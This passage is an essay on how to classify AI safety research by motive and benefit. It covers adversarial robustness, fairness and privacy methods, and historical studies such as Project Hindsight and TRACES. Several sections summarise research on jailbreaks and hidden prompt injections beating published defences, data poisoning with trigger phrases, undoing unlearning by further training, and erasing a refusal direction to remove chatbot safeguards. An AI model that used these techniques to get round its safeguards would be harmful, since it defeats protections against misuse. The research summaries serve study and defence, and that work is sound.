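Their criticism does not apply to everyone. They praised older work on spam, including a filter built to resist a trick that spammers were using at the time. They also accepted that there are good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes, and urged researchers to state them. They pointed out that much of the research began "with no security motivation attached".

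Goodfellow disagreed in the paper itself, arguing that research on small changes to inputs can be useful basic research that may later matter for security. In his 2018 lecture he called the standard rules the fruit fly of the field, "not a current, applied security problem". He had hoped that something simple would solve this toy problem and also work on harder ones. Instead, the best defences came from training directly against the test, and they did not work outside it. Because he had explained how the toy problem was supposed to help, he and others could see by 2018 that it had not helped in that way.

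### What a stated security motive is worth

A mismatch between a paper's stated motive and its method does not prove that the motive was insincere. Much the same introduction could come from researchers who cared about attackers and adopted the field's usual rules without examining them, or from researchers who started with an interesting puzzle and added a sentence about self-driving cars because reviewers expected one.

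An invented calculation shows how little the introduction reveals. Suppose that 30% of the people writing defence papers are mainly motivated by security. Of these, 90% say so in the paper, and so do 60% of the others, because it is the customary way to begin. The chance that an author who gives a security motive really has one is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

The statement has raised the estimate only from 30% to 39%. Now suppose that 30% of the security-motivated authors test their defence on a system that someone actually attacks, but only 3% of the others do. The chance for an author who runs such a test is

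(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03) ≈ 81%

The test is better evidence because only someone interested in the answer is likely to make the effort to run it. By this standard, the case for a security motive is much stronger for the work of Biggio's group on real PDF malware than for most of the 70 papers.

The same reasoning applies to safety motives and complicates the dispute over robustness papers in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. Gilmer's list of papers that treat robustness as security includes one by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, whose verification work Riedel and Deibel had accepted as motivated by TAI. Both labels can be right, since researchers may work on a security problem because they worry about advanced AI. Classifying papers by topic avoids the question, because robustness papers are counted whatever their motive.

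### How robust current models are

Language models have made adversarial examples a practical safety problem. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and users look for wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets past the refusal. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. These attacks happen in practice, and the attackers are not limited to small changes to the input.

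Two results from late 2025 suggest that defences have improved but remain breakable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nicholas Carlini had also helped to break many of the 18 image defences. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported finding, in every system it had examined, a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous requests. For questions about biological misuse, however, the time its experts needed to find one had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Newer models have come out since and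 may be harder to break.

Safety researchers mostly took a warning and a testing method from the earlier work. The warning is that a model can do very well on average and still fail on inputs that someone has chosen carefully. The method is to let an attacker adapt to a defence before trusting it, which image researchers learned to do after others broke their published defences. Developers also still train models on the failures that testers find, a looser form of adversarial training. The specific defences against small changes to images have been much less useful, as Goodfellow had already concluded in 2018.

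### Whether anyone foresaw the payoff

As with DeepDream, whether this payoff was unforeseen depends on how specifically a coder describes it.

Who predicted the benefit of research on adversarial examples depends on which benefit is meant. Security researchers predicted in 2004 that people would manipulate the inputs of any deployed model they had a reason to fool. Dalvi and colleagues described spammers and filter designers as playing a game that never ends, and Biggio's group told designers to plan for attackers in advance. OpenAI predicted in 2017 that adversarial examples would help researchers study how advanced systems might depart from their designers' intentions. None of these groups predicted the benefit of jailbreak resistance in chatbots that can explain how to make weapons, because no such chatbots existed then.

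A coder therefore needs to decide how specifically to describe benefits before looking at the cases, because almost every benefit counts as foreseen when described very generally and almost none when described very specifically. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the researchers named the kind of harm and the kind of system. Biggio's group named the harm, deliberate evasion, and a kind of system that included neural networks, so the benefit of their work should count as foreseen in the broad sense of safety.

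The 2013 paper by Szegedy's group is the best candidate for research with an unforeseen benefit. The group was studying representation and accuracy, and its work helped start a field that now matters to safety. But Biggio's group found a similar weakness the same year while looking for security problems. This weakens the example, because security researchers would have had the basic finding even without the Szegedy paper.

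Szegedy's group showed, as Biggio's had not, that imperceptible changes could fool the best image classifiers and that the same changes fooled networks trained on different data. According to Goodfellow, this work first made deep learning researchers pay attention to adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the research that followed developed mostly without close connections to the older security literature. Curiosity brought in many more researchers, who then spent years working under rules that security specialists could have told them were unrealistic.

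The history gives little support to the claim that requiring a written theory of impact would have blocked useful work. Dalvi and Biggio wrote theories of impact without being asked, naming who would attack, what would fail, and what designers should do. Szegedy's group could have cited the accuracy gains they measured as their theory of impact. A funder who accepted only benefits to safety, narrowly defined, would have rejected all three papers, but would probably have funded the 2017 work at OpenAI.

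### A safety institute becomes a security institute

Labels can also change while the work stays much the same. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, whose jailbreak tests are described above, the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

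The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It kept testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks and how easily users could get past their safeguards, and it kept funding alignment research. If two of its researchers had published similar jailbreak studies, one in January 2025 and one in March, a coder who labels papers by employer and recognises safety organisations by their names would count only the January study as safety research. OpenAI had made the opposite change in 2017, when it presented adversarial examples, a familiar security problem, as an AI safety problem.

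Besides renaming the institute, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A coder who uses the broad sense of safety would find that its official remit had narrowed, even though most of its technical work had not changed.

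## Fairness and privacy research

Researchers who work on fairness or privacy usually say openly that their work is motivated by harms such as biased lending decisions or leaks of personal data. A coder can therefore identify the motive without interviews like Olah's and without judging whether a line about self-driving cars is sincere. The coder still has to decide whether those harms count as safety issues.

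Researchers disagree about whether fairness and privacy research counts as safety research. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the experience of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Fairness and privacy research is usually grouped with AI ethics.

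### The boundary drawn in 2016

Amodei and colleagues drew an early but not very clear line between fairness and privacy research and their own subject. In the introduction to *Concrete Problems*, they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but chose to discuss accidents, which they called "another class of problem". They added that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. A coder who relies only on this passage will put fairness and privacy outside safety.

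Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" and describes many of them as overlapping with accidents. Transparency covers interpretability, and security covers adversarial examples, so all four of the hard-to-label research areas are on the list. A coder who uses it to exclude fairness should therefore exclude interpretability too.

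### Critch's ratings

Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, tried to separate the two senses of safety in a 2020 essay, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He used "AI safety" for avoiding any risk from AI, including car crashes, and "existential safety" for avoiding risks comparable to human extinction. He scored ten research areas on how much they help with existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective.

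| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 |
| Minimising side effects | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3/10 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2/10 |
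| Learning human preferences | 1/10 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 |

Fairness scored higher than side effects and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. It also scored far above preference learning, which many alignment researchers had taken up because they worried about advanced AI.

The ranking follows from Critch's view of how technical research helps. Governments and the public make demands of AI companies, such as that their systems be fair or not cause human extinction. A company can resist a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it, and this claim is more believable if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away. Developing the methods early makes the demand harder to dismiss. People were already demanding fairness, so progress on it strengthens the case that AI can be governed. Critch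 also hoped that fairness research would get computer scientists thinking about whole societies and help prevent AI from concentrating power. Preference learning scored badly because companies would fund it anyway to sell products, and because it could speed up the release of powerful systems.

Critch noted that most fairness research "has not been done with existential safety in mind". If he is right about its value, a large field helps narrow safety mostly without being motivated by it. But his score is a forecast, and he did not point to a catastrophe that fairness research had made less likely. The score also depends on where he expects disaster to come from. Someone who mainly fears a single system escaping its developers' control will probably rate fairness research much lower, because they will care less about whether companies get used to meeting public demands.

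### The case for counting every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense of the term, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Because this definition depends on a project's aim, a coder could apply it to most fairness and privacy papers by reading only the introduction.

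They argue that a definition of the field should explain what its typical projects have in common and help reduce harm. On the first point, they argue that work on robustness, interpretability and training from human feedback mostly consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. A definition restricted to future catastrophes would therefore separate two problems that have the same cause.

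Their second concern is gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only one might present its results as a lesson about future systems. That team's members would probably already accept the narrow definition, so the field would be choosing research partly by its authors' beliefs. This is close to Steinhardt's complaint about branding in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*.

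Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out some fairness research. They point out that researchers disagree about whether fairness can be measured, and that accountability research may aim more at justice for people already harmed than at preventing harm. A paper on what fairness means could therefore fall outside safety, while a paper on reducing bias in lending decisions falls inside it. ETO draws the same line.

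*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) supports the broad sense with a literature review. The researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. They excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, so their selection also depended partly on motive. The largest group, 110 papers, dealt with noisy or unusual data. Only 20 dealt with "undesirable behaviour", a category that includes arguments about superintelligent AI. They concluded that AI safety research continues ordinary engineering safety work, such as in aviation, and that people should stop treating extinction as its defining concern.

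The search terms partly explain this result. To match the search, a paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians commonly use "robust" for methods that tolerate noisy data. A fairness paper without any of these words could enter the review only through the citations. The review is good evidence that many researchers who call their work safe or robust are not thinking about extinction, but it can't settle how people ought to use the word "safe".

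### The case for keeping the narrow sense

Defenders of the narrow sense of safety worry mainly that if the term covers every harm, work on catastrophes may get a smaller share of the money and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority. If work on them prevents more harm than other work, a field that judges projects on their merits will still choose it.

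The best answer to this is that people cannot judge the two kinds of work equally well. Biased hiring software already has victims, data and regulators, which a catastrophe that has not happened lacks. A committee comparing projects one by one will tend to prefer benefits it can measure, even if a small reduction in the chance of disaster would be worth more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems has the advantage of being easier to assess. They also suspect that catastrophic risks would turn out not to deserve priority, so a reader who disagrees has good reason to expect their definition to misdirect resources.

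There is also a practical complaint that "AI safety" has become a less useful term. *Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of the British AI institute, describes the adoption of the term around 2015 as an attempt to make worry about extinction respectable by including problems such as car crashes, and gives *Concrete Problems* (2016) as an example. The attempt partly worked, but the term no longer identified people who worried about extinction. Others popularised "AI existential safety" to resist this dilution, and a fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes *Concrete Problems* as turning philosophers' concerns about existential risk into a technical agenda. Both accounts can be true, since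 the paper made an unusual concern look like normal engineering.

Politics is another reason for caution. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* warned in 2024 that including questions such as which ethnicities an image generator depicts could make conservatives see all safety work as "woke AI". Britain's decision the next year to keep bias out of its institute's remit suggests the concern was realistic. Supporters of a broad definition have a political argument too. Kasirzadeh argued in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that talk of extinction can make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

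Researchers can classify papers by the narrow definition without endorsing it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how research on race fits into AI safety, uses that definition because it determines which risks AI companies act on. Its ethics category includes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 976 on privacy and surveillance. Research on social bias in language models also goes in that category unless a paper studies the bias mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. The researchers acknowledge that their finding about where race research falls follows partly from how they defined the categories.

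When recording safety benefits, using one sense of "safety" consistently matters more than which sense the coder chooses. If a coder uses the narrow sense for motives and the broad sense for benefits, a method for protecting privacy has no safety motive, but every phone number it protects counts as a safety benefit. The coder would then record an unforeseen benefit even though the method did what its inventors intended. Three methods from privacy and fairness research show which benefits remain when the coder counts only benefits to safety in the narrow sense.

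### Training with differential privacy

Martín Abadi and colleagues wrote *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) because training data often contain sensitive information that a model should not expose. Amodei and colleagues cited it as an example of privacy research.

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

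Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without Ann's medical record has a 1% chance of producing a certain sentence about her. If δ is negligible, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, and to at most 7.4% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, the formula multiplies the 1% by almost 3,000, so it sets no useful limit.

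Abadi and colleagues achieved this by changing one part of ordinary training. For each example i in a batch of L examples, they calculate the gradient gᵢ, which shows how the example would change the model's parameters. They clip any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, add up the results, and add random noise:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖₂ / C)

g̃ = (1/L) × [Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)]

N(0, σ²C²I) is random noise drawn separately for each parameter, and σ sets its strength. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is shorter than 1, so it stays the same. No example can contribute more than C, so noise in proportion to C can hide whether any one example was in the training data. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn. On handwritten digits, the private network was right 97% of the time with ε at 8 and 90%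 with ε at 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained from the start with differential privacy. It has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text. Google's testers gave it the beginnings of passages from its training data and found no detectable memorisation, but they also judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Protecting people's data is a benefit in the broad sense, though here it came with a large loss of capability.

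For narrow safety, differential privacy would mainly be useful against poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to give a model a hidden behaviour. Because it limits each record's influence, it should also limit what a few planted records can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), confirmed this for small numbers of records and found that the protection weakens as the attacker adds more. The factor e^ε, which bounds how much one record can change the probability of any output, becomes e^(kε) for k records.

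Differential privacy's guarantee weakens as an attacker plants more documents, which is a serious limitation for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in a 2025 study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 planted documents could make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, and only one sequence per document, the limit on the combined influence of 250 documents is a factor of e^500, which guarantees nothing. The noise added during training might still weaken such an attack in practice. Differential privacy also cannot keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, because it hides individual records, and facts about pathogens appear in many.

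### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed it in 2015 for people who want their data removed from a system and for security teams that need to remove data an attacker has polluted. They rewrote simple learning algorithms so that the model depended on a few sums over the training data. To remove a record, the operator subtracts its contribution from the sums and recalculates the model.

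Neural networks cannot be reduced to a few sums, and the need for a way to remove data from them grew in 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect with its right to have personal data erased. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. If 100,000 records are split into 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining on at most 5,000. The deletion is exact because none of the resulting models was trained on the record. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count research on efficient unlearning as safety research and place it under badly specified systems, along with privacy violations.

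*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, 2024) uses unlearning for a different purpose, preventing catastrophic misuse, so its motive is plainly narrow safety. Its multiple-choice questions measure knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The paper also introduces a method meant to remove that knowledge, which trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal activity while harmless text produces the same activity as before. Scores on the dangerous questions fell close to chance, and general knowledge declined only slightly.

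The new purpose is much harder to achieve. A person who asks for deletion can point to particular records, but nobody can list every document that contributes to a model's understanding of viruses. Li and colleagues also apply their method to a model already trained on the data, so the knowledge may be hidden instead of removed. Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), tested this by training unlearned models a little further, and could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. This weakness matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because a company can refuse to let customers retrain a model it keeps on its own servers.

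O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got better results in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the data before training. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering produces a model that never saw the data, which is the standard Bourtoule and colleagues set for privacy, though it does so without any unlearning.

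Mostly the name, the goal and a standard for success carried over from privacy research to research on removing weapons knowledge from models. Li and colleagues' method had little to do with the earlier techniques for splitting data and recalculating sums. Someone worried about weapons would probably have thought of removing the knowledge even if Europe had never passed a privacy law, so this is a weak example of an unforeseen benefit of privacy research.

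### Erasing a concept from a model's representations

The third method began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on news articles reproduced the stereotype in the paper's title. They worried that software built on such embeddings would amplify it.

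They compared pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction g in which the vectors differed by gender. For words that should be neutral, they then removed the part of the vector w that lay along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here g has length 1, and w · g measures how far w points along it. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, that g is (0.6, 0.8), and that "programmer" is (2, 1). Then w · g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and

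w′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new vector has no component along g, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Suppose "homemaker" is (−2, 0). Its component along g is −1.2, and subtracting that component gives (−1.28, 0.96), which also has no gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescaled the vectors to a standard length, which doesn't affect this point. In their tests, people judged 19% of the automatically generated analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it.

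The two new vectors still point in opposite directions, so a program could tell the words apart without g. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found the same thing in real embeddings. After this treatment, a clustering program could still separate words that had leaned male from words that had leaned female with 92.5% accuracy. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen, Goldberg and a colleague therefore trained a classifier to detect gender, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until new classifiers failed. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found a formula that prevents every linear classifier (one that relies on a weighted sum) from detecting a concept, while changing the vectors as little as possible. They named fairness as one use and interpretability as another, because researchers can erase a concept to see how a model behaves without it.

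The projection that fairness researchers used to remove an unwanted stereotype can also remove a safeguard from a chatbot. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a direction associated with refusing requests in the internal activity of each of 13 openly available models. After the direction was erased, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

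*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) uses erasure to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers identified directions linked to the unwanted behaviour and erased them throughout this training, so that the model had to learn the task without them. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer, and the models did the task as well as before. The result is encouraging, but someone first has to find the right directions and recognise what they mean. The method was also tested on a fault that researchers had induced on purpose, and a more capable model could represent a dangerous tendency in ways a single projection would miss.

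### How each line is coded

| Work | Stated reason | Broad safety motive? | Narrow safety motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | Protect people whose data train a model | Yes | No |
| Cao and Yang, 2015 | Let systems forget private or polluted data | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Remove knowledge that helps with weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | Avoid amplifying gender stereotypes | Yes | No |
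| Belrose and colleagues, 2023 | Improve fairness and interpretability | Mixed | Not stated |
| Casademunt and colleagues, 2025 | Stop training from causing unintended behaviour | Yes | Yes |

A coder who labels individual papers can answer yes or no for most of these rows. Unlearning and concept erasure each began with a broad motive and later attracted researchers with a narrow one, so a coder who labels whole lines of work needs to mark both as "mixed" and record when the narrow motive appeared. Differential privacy has remained almost entirely a privacy method. *LEACE* needs a mixed label even as a single paper, because its fairness motive is about preventing harm and its interpretability motive may or may not be.

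Concept erasure is the strongest of the three examples of research that helped safety in the narrow sense without aiming at it. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied stereotyping in word embeddings, a problem that does not resemble a chatbot turning malicious after training on bad code. The example is limited because the formula is elementary geometry that safety researchers could have applied without them. Bolukbasi and colleagues were also trying to prevent a harm from AI, so their work was safety-motivated in the broad sense. It therefore counts as an example only if "safety" is used in the narrow sense throughout.

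## Counts of undirected research in defence, technology and medicine

Before AI safety researchers argued about undirected research, three American projects tried to measure its value by counting. Each started with successful inventions, traced the research behind them, and labelled that research by its purpose. In the 1960s the Defense Department traced weapons and attributed 0.2% of the contributing work to undirected science. TRACES, a 1968 study for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, traced civilian inventions and attributed about 70% to research with no practical mission. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced advances in heart and lung medicine and classified 62% of the key articles as basic research.

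Weapons, video recorders and heart treatments may well depend on basic science to different degrees, but the projects that studied them also differed in who did the coding, how far back they looked, and whose purpose they recorded.

### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending was producing better weapons. It assigned teams of its own scientists and engineers to study 20 systems, including the Minuteman missile, a torpedo, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), each team compared a system with its predecessor, listed the new science and technology in it, and traced each item back to the people responsible. The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They spent about three months on each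 system and documented 710 events in total, and they estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

Of these events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science made up 0.2% of the total. Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, and his colleagues put it at 0.3%. Either figure amounts to one or two of the 710 events. Sherwin and his colleagues also found that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of events.

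"Undirected" had more than one meaning. One definition was based on what the researcher was doing. Directed research started from a stated problem and ended with a report to whoever posed it, while undirected research started from an observation and ended with a report to other scientists. Another definition was based on the funder, and undirected research meant work that was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission.

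The coders classified eight events in the history of the transistor as directed because they all took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which the final report calls "obviously applications oriented". If they had marked these eight as undirected, the number of undirected events would have risen from one or two to nine or ten, or about 1.3% of all events. The undirected share of the roughly 64 science events would have risen from about 2% to about 15%, though most of the work behind the weapons would still have been directed.

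The teams also defined motive very narrowly. They recorded what had led directly to the new idea, but not why the researcher had the job, whether he had asked for the work, or what drove him personally. Even so, many researchers found it hard to choose between two neighbouring categories of motive. The teams separately recorded how researchers had come to work on their problem. The most common answer was a routine assignment, for 48% of events, but for 9.5% the idea had arisen spontaneously. These events were not necessarily undirected, since a spontaneous idea can still concern a weapon, but they show that the 0.2% is a poor measure of how often researchers followed their own ideas.

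The counts also depended on a time limit, since the teams generally traced technology back only to 1945 and science to 1935. Research aimed at a problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so the limit probably excluded the slowest work. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but these were too old to count as events.

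Comparing each weapon with its predecessor had a similar effect. Sherwin and Isenson, in *Project Hindsight*, reported that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when the earlier system was designed. The figure is low partly because the teams were looking for what the earlier system lacked, so any science that both systems relied on was left out.

Sherwin and his colleagues, who ran the project, wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it mostly reached engineers through general theories, handbooks, textbooks and university courses. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also warned readers not to take the findings as a rejection of fundamental research, since people who knew no wave mechanics were unlikely to have invented the transistor.

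Every event counted equally, so the transistor's eight events had the same weight as eight small improvements in manufacturing. The teams defended this by arguing that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and heavy. That is a good argument about what one missile needs, but a weaker one about which research to support, because transistors are useful in almost every later system. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, later criticised the project on this point, among others.

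### TRACES

The project's early results caused an argument in Washington in 1966. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, writing in *Science*, one section of a draft began with the conclusion that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons studied. The NSF and the White House's science office expressed concern while the draft was circulating, and the published version instead emphasised that science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials doubted the results were directly relevant to basic research in general, but were considering using the same methods to study it.

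The NSF responded by commissioning TRACES from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The researchers traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. They set no 20-year limit, and some of the events they traced dated from the 1850s. Their history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895, peaked in the 1930s, and ended in the early 1950s, when computers created a commercial use for the materials.

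TRACES sorted events into three types. Non-mission research was "motivated by the search for knowledge", without special regard for its application. Mission-oriented research developed information for a specific application. The third type covered prototypes and engineering design. About 70% of events were non-mission, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The definition depends on the researcher's motive, but the coders had to infer that motive from documents for events many decades old. A separate team classified the events for each innovation, using less detailed rules than the Defense Department's teams had used.

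### How much of the gap comes from the method

Critics of Hindsight blamed its short time horizon. The published TRACES figures allow a rough test of this. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose that there were 100 events, of which 70 were non-mission and the other 30 were all mission-oriented. A 20-year limit would leave 21 of the first group and about 19 of the second, so the non-mission share would be

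21 / (21 + 19) ≈ 53%

If the other 30 had all been late development work inside the limit, the share would be 21 / 51, or about 41%. The shorter horizon therefore explains a drop from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is still far above 0.2%.

The definitions probably explain more. Besides the 9% of events they classified as science, the Defense Department's teams classified 27% as generic technology, such as general-purpose transistors and rocket propellants, developed without one particular weapon in mind. TRACES counted research as mission-oriented only if it had a specific application. If a coder applied that rule strictly and counted everything else as non-mission, Hindsight's non-mission share could be as high as 36%.

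Limiting one study to 20 years lowers its figure from 70% to roughly 41% to 53%, and using a loose category in the other raises its figure from 0.2% to roughly 36%. Both adjustments are crude, and the second is generous because it includes work on rocket propellants, which was hardly done for the sake of pure knowledge.

Two researchers, one of them a NASA employee, made a similar case in 2019. They compared the two studies' categories and found that TRACES might have agreed with Hindsight if the coders had read the definitions differently. Two kinds of work that Hindsight counted as technology, developing a new material and showing that a new concept works, could count as non-mission research under TRACES. They also suspected that TRACES undercounted mission-oriented research because it stopped counting at the moment of innovation. The Defense Department's teams had kept counting into a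 weapon's development, when many of the engineering events happened.

The same two researchers defended the 20-year limit. In Hindsight's systems, events became rarer more than about five years before development began, which suggested to them that looking back further than 20 years would find little. This is reasonable evidence about engineering but weaker evidence about undirected science, which the Defense Department itself had found could take longer than 20 years to be used.

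They also pointed out that Hindsight followed upgrades to existing weapons, while TRACES followed new technologies. An upgrade may need mainly engineering even if the original invention needed a lot of basic science. They expected that a repeat of Hindsight 50 years later would give similar results for engineering-heavy systems, but nobody had carried one out.

Each sponsor's study reached a conclusion that supported its own budget. The Defense Department found that research directed at its needs produced better weapons, and the NSF found that innovation depended on research without a mission. The choice of inventions, starting date and wording of two definitions was enough to produce these results without any dishonesty.

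### Comroe and Dripps

Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians which advances in heart and lung medicine were most important, then had specialists vote on the list. With the help of consultants, they examined 4,000 articles connected with the top ten advances and judged 2,500 of them essential. Their history of the electrocardiogram ran from the first observations of electricity in ancient times, through Galvani and Volta, to the first human recordings.

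They reported that 41% of the articles they judged essential to later clinical advances were not clinically oriented when the research was done, and that 62% described basic research. The first figure concerns the researchers' aim and the second concerns the kind of work. If both percentages refer to the same articles, 59% were clinically oriented, so at least 21% (62 + 59 − 100) were basic research with a clinical aim, or about a third of all the basic research. Quoting only the 62% as evidence for undirected research would therefore include many scientists who had a clinical aim.

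The rule behind the first figure counted an article as clinically oriented if it mentioned an interest in some disease even in passing, although the work might have been done entirely on animals to answer a basic question. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist, explained this on Speaking of Research, a website that defends the use of animals in research, and concluded that 41% was an underestimate. He may be right, but some researchers with a real clinical aim would also have mentioned a disease only in passing.

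In 1987 Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. They had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, whether they had asked more than 40, or why they asked only physicians. They also had not reported how many specialists voted or how they combined the votes. Smith wanted bigger and better studies.

In *From bedside to bench*, a report first issued in 2003, Grant, Green and Mason (2010) tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very sick or premature newborns. They wanted to check the study because people often cited it to support increases in spending on basic research, which had risen at British research councils from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. They concluded that the original, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

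They then tried another method, polling experts to choose five advances, such as mechanical ventilation and replacing the natural substance that keeps the lungs open. They searched for recent articles on each advance, kept the 5% with the most citations, collected everything those articles cited, kept the top 5% of that, and so on. Of the research behind the advances from about 17 years back, between 2% and 21% was basic, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 62%.

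But Grant and colleagues classified each article by the journal that published it, which is like labelling a researcher by employer. A commenter on Ringach's post noted that *Immunology*, the group's example of a journal for "clinical investigation", mostly publishes basic research. Grant later told Ringach that the classification was "too crude", and Grant and colleagues had cautioned in their report against reading too much into the results.

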